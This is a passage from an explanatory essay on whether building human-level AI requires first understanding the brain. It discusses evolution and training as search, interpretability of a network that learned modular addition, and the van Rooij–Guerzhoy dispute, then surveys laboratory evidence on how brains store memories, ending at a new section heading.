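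Kurzweil also argued that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. If that continues, the complexity brake will slow neuroscience without necessarily slowing AI. Allen and Greaves thought the brake also applied to AI built from scratch. But AI Impacts found too little support in their article to evaluate this claim, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed.

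### Evolution and other searches

Understanding a mind is not logically necessary for producing one, since natural selection produced human brains without any understanding of how they work. Genes changed at random, animals with useful changes left more offspring, and the process repeated for a very long time.

It is harder to say how much this should encourage engineers. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that any intelligent observers will find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails on a trillion other planets for each one where it succeeds. Our existence is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Octopuses and crows are better evidence, because their ancestors separated from ours long ago and they still evolved impressive problem-solving. That suggests that evolution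 didn't need extraordinary luck to get part of the way to human-level intelligence. But as far as we know, human-level intelligence itself evolved only once.

Engineers can run searches of this kind too. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a computerised form of natural selection to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. It used 37 logic gates, which hardly seemed enough for the job. As Byrnes recounts, the circuit behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, and it didn't use all its transistors as on/off switches. Some of its parts seem to have influenced one another through stray electrical effects. Thompson did not try to explain in his paper how the circuit worked.

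Training a neural network is also a search, though backpropagation makes it less random. Researchers can sometimes examine the trained network and work out the method that training produced.

### A worked example: modular addition

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and to subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, so the answer is 37. They trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

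At first the network memorised the training questions and failed on the others. Many thousands of training steps later, it began to answer the unseen questions correctly, so it must have acquired a general method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues examined the weights and found that the method used trigonometry.

It works by treating numbers as positions on a circle. For some whole number k, the number n sits at the angle 2πkn/113, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the values for the two inputs, a and b, using rules that students learn at school, such as

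cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

This gives the position of a + b. There is no need for a separate step to subtract 113, because adding 113 to a number turns it a whole number of times around the circle and leaves it in the same place. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is exactly 1 when c is right and lower otherwise.

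One value of k is not enough in practice, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With k = 14, the correct answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, 37 totals 5 and 45 about 1.4. To check their account, the researchers deleted the components for these five values from the network, and its performance collapsed, while deleting the other components did no harm.

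The researchers chose the questions, the design of the network and the training rule. None of these contained any trigonometry, and the network gave correct answers before anyone understood how it worked. This is a counterexample to the claim that people must understand a method before they can build a machine that uses it.

Addition is also an easy case because it has one exact rule and a computer can check every answer. The researchers understood the task completely, even though they didn't know the method. Nobody can fully specify human-level capability, so anyone training a system to reach it has to rely on examples and tests that cover it imperfectly.

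### Birds and aircraft

Lincoln Cannon replied to Allen in 2011 with *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. But Allen and Greaves had argued in their article, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discussed, that simulating a bird's flight takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy, because the diagram does not show how everything works together.

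People did not have to copy a bird to build a flying machine. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but biologists did not identify a main source of lift in many insects, a swirl of air along the front edge of the wing, until the 1990s. Evolution often produces intricate designs even where a simpler one would work, so the complexity of a wing was poor evidence of how complicated a flying machine had to be. The complexity of the brain may be equally poor evidence of how complicated an AI has to be.

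The Wrights did understand a good deal about flight, however. They worked with an equation for lift:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × C

Here C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air pressure. The usual value of k was 0.005, while the Wrights' own measurements gave about 0.0033, so anyone using the old value would expect about 50% more lift than the wing produced. In 1901 the Wrights built a wind tunnel and tested model wings of many shapes. Their success shows that builders can solve a problem without knowing how nature solves it, but it gives no reason to think they can do so without any theory. AI has no equation for intelligence comparable to the one for lift.

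Aircraft also match birds only in some respects. They are faster and carry far more, but an airliner cannot perch on a branch or find its own food. The fair comparison for human-level intelligence would be a machine that could do nearly everything a bird does.

Flight is also a precedent that people chose because it succeeded. By 1939 physicists had worked out how nuclear fusion powers the sun, but nearly ninety years later nobody runs a commercial fusion power station. Knowing that fusion was possible and how it worked in the sun did not let engineers predict when they could build one.

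### Byrnes on learning algorithms

The procedure that trains a network can be short, even if the finished network has hundreds of billions of weights. Byrnes thinks the brain is similar. On this view, the neocortex, which is most of the cortex, is a large and fairly uniform machine. It learns patterns in what a person senses and does, builds a model that predicts what comes next, and uses the model to choose actions that bring more reward. In a later series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes estimated that about 96% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that it does nothing useful for the animal until it has learned something.

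If this is right, most of what makes an adult's brain so hard to decipher comes from learning. Someone building an AI would need the learning algorithm and could let the machine learn the rest. For instance, they might need a rule for how experience changes connections, but not to know which synapses hold a particular memory.

Byrnes even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than the nervous system of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. Any detail of the worm might be an accident or might help in some situation that comes up once in five generations, and it would be very hard to tell which. Human intelligence is a more definite target because it includes known abilities such as holding conversations and inventing technology. The lobster's stomach circuit also has a definite function. It only produces a rhythm, and Byrnes could write a program for that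 in one line.

This would explain how a neuroscientist could reasonably expect the study of the brain to take centuries while an engineer expects AGI within decades. But the argument depends on the learning algorithm being simple, and Byrnes calls the underlying view a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that many people who know more about the brain do not share. Allen and Greaves, for example, thought that evolution had shaped each brain structure for a particular job.

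The neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave a reason to side with them in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). Much animal behaviour is not learned, or depends on innate wiring that makes learning fast. A foal, for example, can stand within hours of birth. Zador agrees with Kurzweil that the genome is too small to specify every connection, but thinks it contains compressed rules for wiring a brain, which evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. A child may therefore learn quickly because much of the brain's structure is innate.

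The size of the genome does not settle the disagreement. Even 1% of the genome's 750 million bytes is enough for a computer program of perhaps 200,000 lines. Such a program would be tiny compared with a list of the brain's synapses, but it would be a very large algorithm to discover. Byrnes accepts that some of the innate machinery matters. The cortex needs suitable connections between its regions from the start, and older parts of the brain have to signal what deserves attention, such as the sound of speech. Byrnes thinks most of the intricate innate design is in those older parts, and that AGI could do without much of it.

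Even on Byrnes's view, this route requires discovering the brain's learning algorithm, so it reduces the neuroscience needed but doesn't eliminate it. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, proposes one candidate, which fits into 50 lines of code and stores memories by switching individual connections on. Overmann's reasons for imitating the brain are largely practical: the brain runs on about 20 watts and can learn from a single experience. But Overmann also grants that systems developed from today's methods may pass tests that define AGI by what it can do. If so, human-level intelligence in that sense would not require imitating the brain, though imitation could make it more energy-efficient and adaptable.

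### Van Rooij's theorem

If training on data could never produce human-like behaviour, builders would have to rely on the approaches that need more neuroscience. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved something close to this impossibility. They accept that thinking can be treated as a form of computation, but they oppose what they call "makeism", the attempt to build machines that mimic human intelligence. They would prefer researchers to use computational models as theories of the mind.

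They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method and has ideal data. The data consist of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is what a person did in it, drawn from some probability distribution D. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

B is the set of all available behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. If 5 out of 100 behaviours would be human-like, a program that picked at random would succeed 5% of the time, and the program A only has to beat that by some small margin ε. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as neither the margin nor the chance of finding one shrinks too fast as the situations get larger. This is a very low standard for human-like behaviour, so a proof that nobody can meet it would be striking.

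The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives many examples, each pairing a string of bits, x, with a single bit, y. They know that either some short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and they have to say which. Computer scientists already regard this problem as intractable, meaning that, on the usual assumptions, no method solves every case in a reasonable time.

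Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method that always worked, and somebody fed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. If it found a program that beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it kept failing, none would. The method would then solve a problem that supposedly has no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. They infer that creating human-level cognition by learning from data is intractable, and that AI systems built in the near future can at best be "decoys".

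Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the proof and this conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves), and a method could use that structure to learn from human data while failing on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof does not rule out such a method. It shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

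To show that the argument was flawed, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. None of the steps are affected, because the proof uses no facts about human behaviour. It would therefore also imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but neural networks have labelled them well since 2012. The argument would even apply to telling dark pictures from light ones.

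A similar objection is that children learn much of human behaviour from examples. They may manage this only because they are born with the right predispositions, but a proof about arbitrary distributions leaves out that kind of help. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a presentation by van Rooij, included the qualification that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Real learning methods make such assumptions. Convolutional networks, for example, detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs.

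Guerzhoy also considered ways to repair the proof. One is to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that its distribution is hard to learn, which nobody has done. Another is to find some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. Such parts exist. If a person encrypts messages with secret random keys and uses each key once, a machine can't learn to predict the results from any amount of data. But another person without the keys couldn't predict them either, so failing at this hardly counts against a machine. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

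The two sides still disagree. Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still cite the theorem to support the claim that AI systems cannot realistically approximate human cognition across domains. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a 2026 paper on Guerzhoy's university website, objects more broadly to arguments of this kind, because a worst-case result does not show that typical cases are hard. Guerzhoy seems clearly right on the disputed point. The theorem does not show that training will fail on human behaviour, so it does not support the premise that builders need neuroscience first.

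### Why this does not give a date

Someone can reject the premise that a mind must be understood before it can be built and still expect human-level AI to be centuries away. A search that needs no understanding can take almost any length of time. Evolution took more than three billion years to get from the first cells to people, while a neural network took tens of thousands of training steps to learn modular addition. Mathematicians have proved that no learning method is better than every other across all possible problems, so success depends on how well a method suits the problem. Nobody can yet calculate how well today's methods suit the whole range of human cognitive work, or how much data and computing they would need. The best available evidence is what trained systems can already do and how quickly that is changing.

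AI Impacts made a similar point about Allen and Greaves. Even if progress is slow and the goal is far off, no one can tell whether a field will reach it by 2045 without measuring both the speed and the distance.

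## What laboratory experiments show about how brains store memories

Experiments since 1970 make a good case that many memories depend on particular groups of neurons and on changes in the synapses between them. The objection from neuroscience relies on the claim that nobody knows how a brain stores a memory, which was close to the truth in 1970 but is too strong now. Nearly all of this work uses rodents or sea slugs, though, and the memories are simple ones, such as which box an animal received a shock in.

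The review *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) describes four tests of the idea that synapses store memories. Learning should detectably change synapses. Preventing the change should prevent the learning. Undoing the change later should erase the memory, and making the same change in an animal that never had the experience should create the memory. By far the most evidence comes from preventing the change, and very little comes from creating a memory by changing synapses directly, which would be the most convincing test.

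### Long-term potentiation

In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported an experiment on anaesthetised rabbits. They stimulated a bundle of nerve fibres leading into the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain that mammals need to form memories of places and events. They first sent single test pulses to measure how strongly the neurons at the other end responded. Then they sent a rapid burst, for example 100 pulses per second for three or four seconds, and went back to single pulses. In 15 of 18 rabbits the same test pulse now produced a larger response, and the increase lasted from half an hour to ten hours.

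Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation (LTP). Researchers later found that LTP can last at least a year, and that other patterns of stimulation weaken synapses, an effect called long-term depression (LTD).

As Abraham and colleagues explain, the best-studied form of LTP depends on a molecule called the NMDA receptor, which sits on the receiving side of a synapse. Its channel opens only if neurotransmitter arrives while the receiving neuron is already strongly active. Calcium then flows in and starts to strengthen the synapse. Because both conditions must be met, only synapses in use get stronger. A weak input can become stronger by arriving together with a strong one, which is roughly what an animal needs to connect a smell with a shock.

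LTP that lasts more than a few hours, called late LTP, also requires the neuron to make new proteins. Drugs that stop protein production can block it.

Bliss and Lømo's rabbits were unconscious and learned nothing, so their experiment did not show whether animals use LTP to remember. To test this, researchers needed a way to identify and control the neurons involved in a particular memory.

### Switching memories on with light

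In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) tagged active neurons in mice so that they could later make those neurons fire with light. When a neuron has just been very active, it switches on a gene called c-fos. In these mice, the activity that switched on c-fos also made neurons produce channelrhodopsin, a protein that causes a neuron to fire when blue light reaches it. The drug doxycycline blocked channelrhodopsin production, so by taking mice off the drug for a short time, the researchers could tag only the neurons that were active then. The tagged neurons were in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2–4% of the main cells become active while the animal is in any one place.

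The mice spent time in box A over five days, with the light sometimes on, and showed little fear. They then came off the drug for two days and received shocks in another box, B. Back on the drug, they returned to box A. They behaved normally with the light off, but with it on they spent about 15% of the time frozen, which is how mice react to danger.

The effect was fairly weak at first, since mice that return to the place where they received shocks typically freeze about 60% of the time. The researchers thought they might have tagged too many irrelevant neurons and lit up too few relevant ones. Cutting the time off the drug to one day raised freezing to about 25%. In another group, tagging and lighting neurons on both sides of the brain raised it to about 35%.

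Three control groups make other explanations of the result unlikely. Mice with tagged neurons that never received a shock did not freeze when the light came on. Mice whose neurons made a harmless fluorescent protein in place of channelrhodopsin did not freeze either. In a third group, the researchers tagged the neurons active in a harmless box, C, and then gave the mice shocks in B. These mice had a fear memory, but shining light on the neurons tagged in C did not bring it back.

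Liu and colleagues showed that activating these neurons is enough to produce the fear, but not that the neurons are necessary for it. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that comes closer to showing necessity. Researchers increased the excitability of a small random set of neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, so that those neurons would probably help store a new memory of a frightening tone. After mice learned to fear the tone, the researchers killed those neurons, and the mice stopped freezing when they heard it. These mice could still learn a new fear. Killing a similar number of other neurons did not remove the memory.

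In 2013 Ramirez, Liu and colleagues used tagging to create a false memory in mice. They tagged the neurons that were active while the mice explored a harmless box. The next day they shocked the mice in a different box while using light to reactivate the tagged neurons. When the mice returned to the first box they froze, although they had never been shocked there. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, explain that the animal associates the artificial activation with something new presented at the same time. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, the method worked with tagged cells in the dentate gyrus but not with those in CA1, another part of the hippocampus.

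Light makes a whole neuron fire, activating all its thousands of synapses, so these experiments do not show which synapses matter. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* adds that the tagged neurons might not store the information but only trigger recall in other cells that do. The memory is probably spread across brain regions. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, a 2022 study, tagged cells in several candidate regions and tested whether light could bring back the same fear memory from each. The flash rate also mattered, as earlier studies had found that cells in CA1 respond better to 4 flashes per second than to the 20 that work in the dentate gyrus.

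### Weakening and strengthening the synapses

Nabavi and colleagues (2014) manipulated synapses directly. They made the nerve fibres that carry sound information to a rat's amygdala sensitive to light, then paired flashes on those fibres with shocks until the rats reacted fearfully to the flashes alone. The fear disappeared after the rats received slow flashes, about one per second for 15 minutes, which are known to cause long-term depression (LTD), a weakening of synapses. Fast bursts, which cause long-term potentiation (LTP), a strengthening of synapses, brought the fear back.

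Abraham and colleagues call this the closest anyone had come to creating a memory by changing synapses, but they are unsure whether the memory was stored in the synapses that Nabavi's group changed. It might have been stored further along the pathway, and the signals passing through the weakened synapses might have been too faint to retrieve it. In that case, strengthening the synapses would have restored access to a memory that was still there.

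Later experiments make that explanation less likely. In one, two fear memories shared many of the same neurons in the amygdala. Weakening the synapses involved in one memory impaired it and left the other intact, which is hard to explain if only the choice of neurons matters. Another experiment targeted dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on a neuron's branches where most excitatory synapses sit. Researchers trained mice in a movement task, then used light to shrink the spines that had grown during the training, and the mice lost the skill.

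Spines also seem to explain why relearning is easier than learning. In his chapter of *What is memory?* (Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues, 2016), Tobias Bonhoeffer describes mice that had one eye closed for a few days early in life. Their visual cortex adapted by growing new spines. After the eye was reopened, normal vision returned, but many of the new spines stayed. When the same eye was closed again much later, the cortex adapted faster and grew no additional spines.

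### Engram synapses under the electron microscope

Hebb's theory predicts that neurons active together during learning should become more strongly connected. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) with an electron microscope, which shows every synapse in a piece of tissue. They gave mice shocks in a new box and permanently labelled the neurons that had been active, about 9% of the main cells in two connected areas, CA3 and CA1. A week later they reconstructed blocks of tissue where axons from CA3 meet dendrites in CA1. Each block was about a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre and held roughly 200,000 synapses.

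The labelled neurons showed no strong preference for connecting with one another. Labelled axons made about 85% of their contacts on unlabelled neurons, and unlabelled axons had a similar pattern.

Learning had changed the connections in other ways, however. Most axon endings contact a single spine, but some contact several, and these were about 1.6 times as common on labelled axons as on unlabelled ones. About 26% of those on labelled axons contacted more than two spines, compared with 11% on unlabelled axons. Synapses from labelled axons were also larger, whether or not the receiving neuron had been active during the learning. Mice that had visited the same box without getting a shock showed none of these changes.

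So learning did change the synapses, but how they changed depended mainly on the sending neuron. That contradicts the simple version of Hebb's rule. Earlier work with light microscopes had supported the rule. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams*, a 2021 review, describes a study that found more and larger synapses between CA3 and CA1 neurons when both had been active during fear learning. Uytiepo and colleagues suggest that connections between co-active neurons might strengthen first and the changes they saw might come later. Their study examined three trained mice and two controls at only one point in time, so it cannot show the order of the changes.

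However, Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, found fewer of the complex endings after the same type of fear learning. Fear learning seems to change synapses in CA1, but it is not yet clear exactly how.

### How a memory outlasts its molecules

Synapses contain proteins, and most synaptic proteins have half-lives of only two to five days, according to the studies that Abraham and colleagues cite. The fraction of a protein's original molecules left after t days is

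fraction left = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life in days. With a half-life of five days, about 1.6% are left after a month. After a year the fraction is around 10^-22, so a synapse would have none of its original molecules. Yet people remember things for decades.

In 1984 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, suggested that if several molecules together hold a synapse in its strengthened state, the cell can replace them one at a time without losing that state. Medical Xpress (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Todd Sacktor comparing this to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one.

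Sacktor was part of the team that found a candidate. In *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) studied the proteins PKMζ and KIBRA. PKMζ is an enzyme that strengthens synapses and, unlike its close relatives, is always switched on. It has no obvious way of finding the right synapses, but it can bind to KIBRA, which acts as an anchor at those synapses. Variants of the KIBRA gene are associated with differences in people's memory.

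The team strengthened one set of synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus by stimulating them strongly. Three hours later, they added a drug that stops the two proteins from binding. Over the next four hours, the strengthened synapses returned to their original strength, while unstimulated synapses were unaffected. The strength did not come back after the researchers washed the drug out.

The researchers also trained mice to avoid the part of a slowly rotating platform where they would get a shock. A day later the researchers injected the drug into the hippocampus, and after two more days the mice no longer avoided that part. A different blocking molecule also disrupted memories that were a month old.

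A made-up example shows how a drug that wears off could have a permanent effect. Suppose a synapse loses 20% of its KIBRA–PKMζ complexes every day. If it has at least 50 complexes, they help it gain 20 more a day; otherwise it gains only 2. A synapse with 100 complexes then loses 20 and gains 20 each day, so it stays strong indefinitely. One with 10 loses 2 and gains 2, so it stays weak. If a drug pushes the strong synapse below 50, the number keeps falling toward 10, even after the drug is gone.

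Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, propose a physical basis for such a system. Their model suggests that single pairs of KIBRA and PKMζ cannot preserve a memory, because the pairs separate and free PKMζ breaks down quickly. Groups of three or more pairs can, because the rest of the group holds together while new molecules replace lost ones. AlphaFold 3, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, predicted that such groups can form, but nobody in this study observed them in a real synapse. The drug also erased a four-week-old memory in mice, though each experimental group had only five animals.

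The PKMζ theory met a serious objection in 2013, when researchers bred mice without the PKMζ gene and found that their hippocampal LTP and memory seemed normal. Sacktor's group replied that a related enzyme, PKCι/λ, takes over when PKMζ is missing. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues tested this in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial* (2026) by removing both enzymes from the mouse hippocampus. LTP then faded within one to two hours. The mice could learn to avoid a shock zone during a training session but showed no sign of remembering it the next day.

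This answers the objection well, although much of the evidence comes from one group of collaborators and more work by others would help. KIBRA's role may also be more complicated than that of an anchor. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family*, a 2026 review, reports that mice have worse memory if they make too little or too much KIBRA. The theory also explains only how a synapse stays strong, not what a given pattern of strong synapses represents.

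### A memory that survives without strengthened synapses

Ryan and colleagues (2015) tagged the neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a place where they received shocks, then gave the mice a drug that stops protein production. As expected, the mice later showed no fear in that place, and their tagged neurons lacked the stronger synapses and extra spines that learning normally produces. But when the researchers activated the tagged neurons with light, the mice froze. The memory had survived in some form that the mice could not retrieve by themselves, which the simple synaptic account did not predict.

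Three members of the team offer an explanation in a paper by Poo and colleagues. Tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus had more connections with tagged neurons in CA3 than with untagged ones, even in the mice with amnesia. They therefore think that the pattern of connections holds the memory, while the strength of the connections controls how easily the animal can retrieve it. On this view, synapses still store memories, but not through LTP.

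Abraham and colleagues raise two doubts. The drug may not have stopped all protein production, and synapses elsewhere in the circuit may have strengthened despite it. In a later study, Uytiepo and colleagues saw no preferential connections a week after learning, which also fits the explanation poorly. But they looked at a different part of the circuit, from CA3 to CA1, and in mice with intact memories, which might account for the disagreement.

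Some memories lost to ordinary forgetting also remain in the brain. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, a 2023 study, tagged neurons in 17-day-old mice during fear learning. Mice normally forget what happened to them at that age, but these mice froze at 63 days old when light activated the tagged neurons. A test of what an animal can recall can therefore underestimate what it has stored.

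### Storage inside the cell

Some researchers think that neurons store memories inside themselves, perhaps in the nucleus, and that synapses only help to express them. One piece of evidence comes from Purkinje cells, which are neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to time movements. If an animal regularly gets a puff of air in the eye shortly after a signal, it learns to blink at the right moment, and its Purkinje cells learn to pause their firing at about the time the puff is due.

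The usual explanation for how the cell learns when to pause is that different inputs reach it at different moments, and learning weakens the ones that arrive at the right time. Johansson and colleagues (2014) tested this in ferrets by stimulating the cell's input fibres directly, so that the inputs carried no information about the delay. They also used drugs to block nearby neurons that might have kept time. The cell still learned to pause after the right delay. They concluded that the cell itself can learn a time interval.

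That is a problem for the view that changes in synaptic strength account for all learning. But Abraham and colleagues note that weaker synapses probably contribute to the reduced firing, and suggest that the brain may store memories both inside cells and at synapses. Changes inside cells might work well for simple reflexes, while more complex memories may need changes at particular synapses.

Bédécarrats and colleagues (2018) gave sea slugs of the genus *Aplysia* a series of electric shocks to the tail on two consecutive days. The shocks sensitised the slugs, so that a light touch made them pull in their siphon, a breathing tube, for longer than usual. The researchers then injected RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions within cells, from the nervous systems of these slugs into untrained ones. A day later, the untrained slugs also overreacted to touch. RNA from slugs that had received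 no shocks did not have this effect. A drug that stops cells from attaching certain chemical marks to their DNA prevented the transfer, which suggests that the RNA works by changing which genes are active.

Abraham and colleagues think these results are difficult, perhaps impossible, to reconcile with the idea that memories are stored only in synapses. One of them, David Glanzman, was also an author of the RNA study. The group acknowledges that research on memory transfer in flatworms and rats in the 1960s ended after other laboratories failed to repeat the results. It is also unclear how the injected RNA avoided being broken down.

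Sensitisation is also an unusually easy memory to transfer, because the slug becomes more reactive to touch in general. RNA from trained slugs made isolated sensory neurons more excitable, and that alone might produce the behaviour. Transferring a memory of which of two smells comes before food would be a much harder test, because the RNA would have to affect only certain connections.

The main problem for any theory that puts memories in the nucleus is that a neuron can strengthen one of its connections without strengthening the others. In an earlier experiment on *Aplysia*, researchers grew one sensory neuron in a dish with connections to two motor neurons. They applied five pulses of serotonin, a chemical involved in sensitisation, to one of the connections. Only that connection became lastingly stronger, although both shared the sensory neuron's nucleus. A nucleus that stored the memory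 would need some record of which connection to strengthen, out of thousands in a real brain. Abraham and colleagues say that nobody has explained how it could keep such a record.

### Representational drift

Neurons that respond to something once often do not respond when the animal meets it again, though one would expect them to if particular neurons stored the memory. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular spot, but according to The Transmitter, the cells that stand for a given spot change over time even if the surroundings stay the same. Yaniv Ziv and colleagues reported in 2013 that only 15–25% of the place cells active in mice on one day were also active on another. For fear memories, Uytiepo and colleagues cite a study in which only 16% of the CA1 neurons active during learning were active again at recall.

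The physical connections change too. Abraham and colleagues report that spine replacement in the mouse cortex ranged across studies from 4% in a month to 40% in eight days. In CA1, an average spine lasts only one or two weeks.

Stable behaviour does not require stable neurons, as a tiny network shows. Let an input x pass through one middle unit on its way to the output:

output = w₂ × (w₁ × x)

With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, an input of 1 produces a response of 2 in the middle unit and an output of 6. If w₁ then drifts to 6 and w₂ to 1, the middle unit's response triples, but the output is still 6. A researcher recording from the middle unit would see a large change in how the network represents the input, although the network's behavior has not changed. Larger networks have far more combinations of weights that give the same outputs.

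The two weights in this example have to change together, so a real brain must have some way to coordinate such changes. The overlap between days might be enough. In Ziv's mice, the cells that were active on both days still responded to the same places, and their activity accurately showed where the mouse was. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the brain also keeps adjusting its connections to add new information without losing the old.

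Drift may also be partly systematic. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes evidence that new neurons growing in the hippocampus gradually make memories less specific, so that an animal remembers the gist instead of the details. Preventing this growth kept memories precise.

The Transmitter asked eight memory researchers about the apparent conflict between engrams and drift. All of them thought drift was real, but they disagreed about what it does. None thought memory depended entirely on fixed synapses or entirely on shifting activity. Drift is a good reason to doubt that a memory is a permanent set of synapses, but it is much weaker evidence that connections don't store memories.

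### Gallistel's argument about numbers

The psychologist Randy Gallistel has a more basic objection, which is that synapses are the wrong kind of thing to store a number in a form the brain can use. Animals clearly remember quantities. A desert ant may wander a long way looking for food and then run almost straight back to its nest. If it went 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, its nest is 50 metres away, and it must keep track of both distances to know the way. Gallistel argues that this needs something like a computer's memory, where a mechanism can write a number, read it back and use it in a calculation.

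The strength of a synapse seems unsuitable for storing memories because it mixes several facts. Suppose a synapse gains 2 units of strength each time a shock follows a sound after a short delay, and 1 unit each time the delay is long. A strength of 10 could then come from five short delays or ten long ones, and there would be no way to tell which from the synapse.

But several synapses together can preserve information that a single synapse loses. If a second synapse gains 1 unit for each short delay and 2 for each long one, the two strengths are 10 and 5 after five short delays, and 10 and 20 after ten long ones. Anything that responds to both synapses can tell these histories apart, and with more synapses it could distinguish more possibilities.

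The network from the previous section, which learned modular addition, is also evidence that connection strengths alone can support exact arithmetic. This doesn't fully answer Gallistel, because the network needed many thousands of training steps, while an ant has to record a new distance at once. Brains might do that with ongoing activity, with very fast changes in synapses or with molecules inside cells. Gallistel favours molecules, and Johansson's Purkinje cells fit that view quite well.

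### Controlling a memory without reading it

Researchers can now switch some memories on and off, weaken them, restore them and link them to places where the remembered events did not happen, but they cannot work out the content of a complex memory from a piece of brain tissue.

In the experiments with light, the researchers knew what the memory was about because they had given the mouse the experience, and they knew which neurons to activate because they had tagged them at the time. Liu and colleagues did not need to know how those neurons represented box B, just as someone who knows which button to press can play a recording in a language they don't understand.

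Uytiepo and colleagues also relied on labels. They found differences between the axons of labelled and unlabelled neurons, but no one could tell from their results what the mouse was afraid of or what the box looked like. The neuroscientist Koene (2025) presented their study at a journal club connected with the Memory Decoding Challenge, in which researchers try to decode a "non-trivial memory" from a static map of synapses. This was still a future goal in May 2025. Josselyn and Tonegawa likewise listed how an engram stores information among the open questions.

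Live brain activity is easier to read than stored memories. Researchers can estimate a rat's location from the firing of its place cells alone, but only after they have recorded those cells as the rat explores and matched the firing to the positions they see. They can't match a stranger's stored memories to past events in the same way, because they can't observe the stranger's past.

Researchers know least about the memories that people probably have in mind when they raise the objection. Remembering a conversation, knowing what a mortgage is and following a proof are very different from a mouse freezing in a box. Experiments on mice have revealed little about how a brain stores such memories or combines them in thought.

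### What these experiments mean for building AI

These experiments are relevant to the claim that neuroscience cannot explain memory, which is partly right. They did not test whether a machine needs to store memories as a brain does, and they do not show whether people need to be able to explain memory in the brain to build human-level intelligence.

Many of the unanswered questions matter little for AI trained on data. The weights of an artificial network do not wear out every few days, so engineers don't need anything like KIBRA and PKMζ. If Gallistel is right that intelligence requires a memory that can store and retrieve exact numbers, digital computers already have one. If single neurons can learn time intervals, a programmer can give an artificial unit a timer. Language models work even though engineers often cannot say where a model stores a particular fact in its weights.

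This work is more useful to researchers who want to copy the brain's learning methods. They need to know which connections change after an experience, how much they change, and how the brain protects old memories while adding new ones. The experiments have given them some useful clues, such as the double condition for LTP, but also conflicting results about whether neurons that are active together wire together. Researchers do not yet have a rule to copy that accounts for all of these findings.

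The open questions matter most for emulation, because copying a particular brain requires knowing what to copy. A sufficiently detailed electron-microscope scan might capture the memories if they are held in the pattern and size of synapses. But if some memories depend on RNA, chemical marks on DNA or a timing mechanism inside the cell, a scan of the wiring would not capture them, and the brain might store much more than we would estimate by counting its synapses.

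## What neuroscientists say when asked how memories are stored

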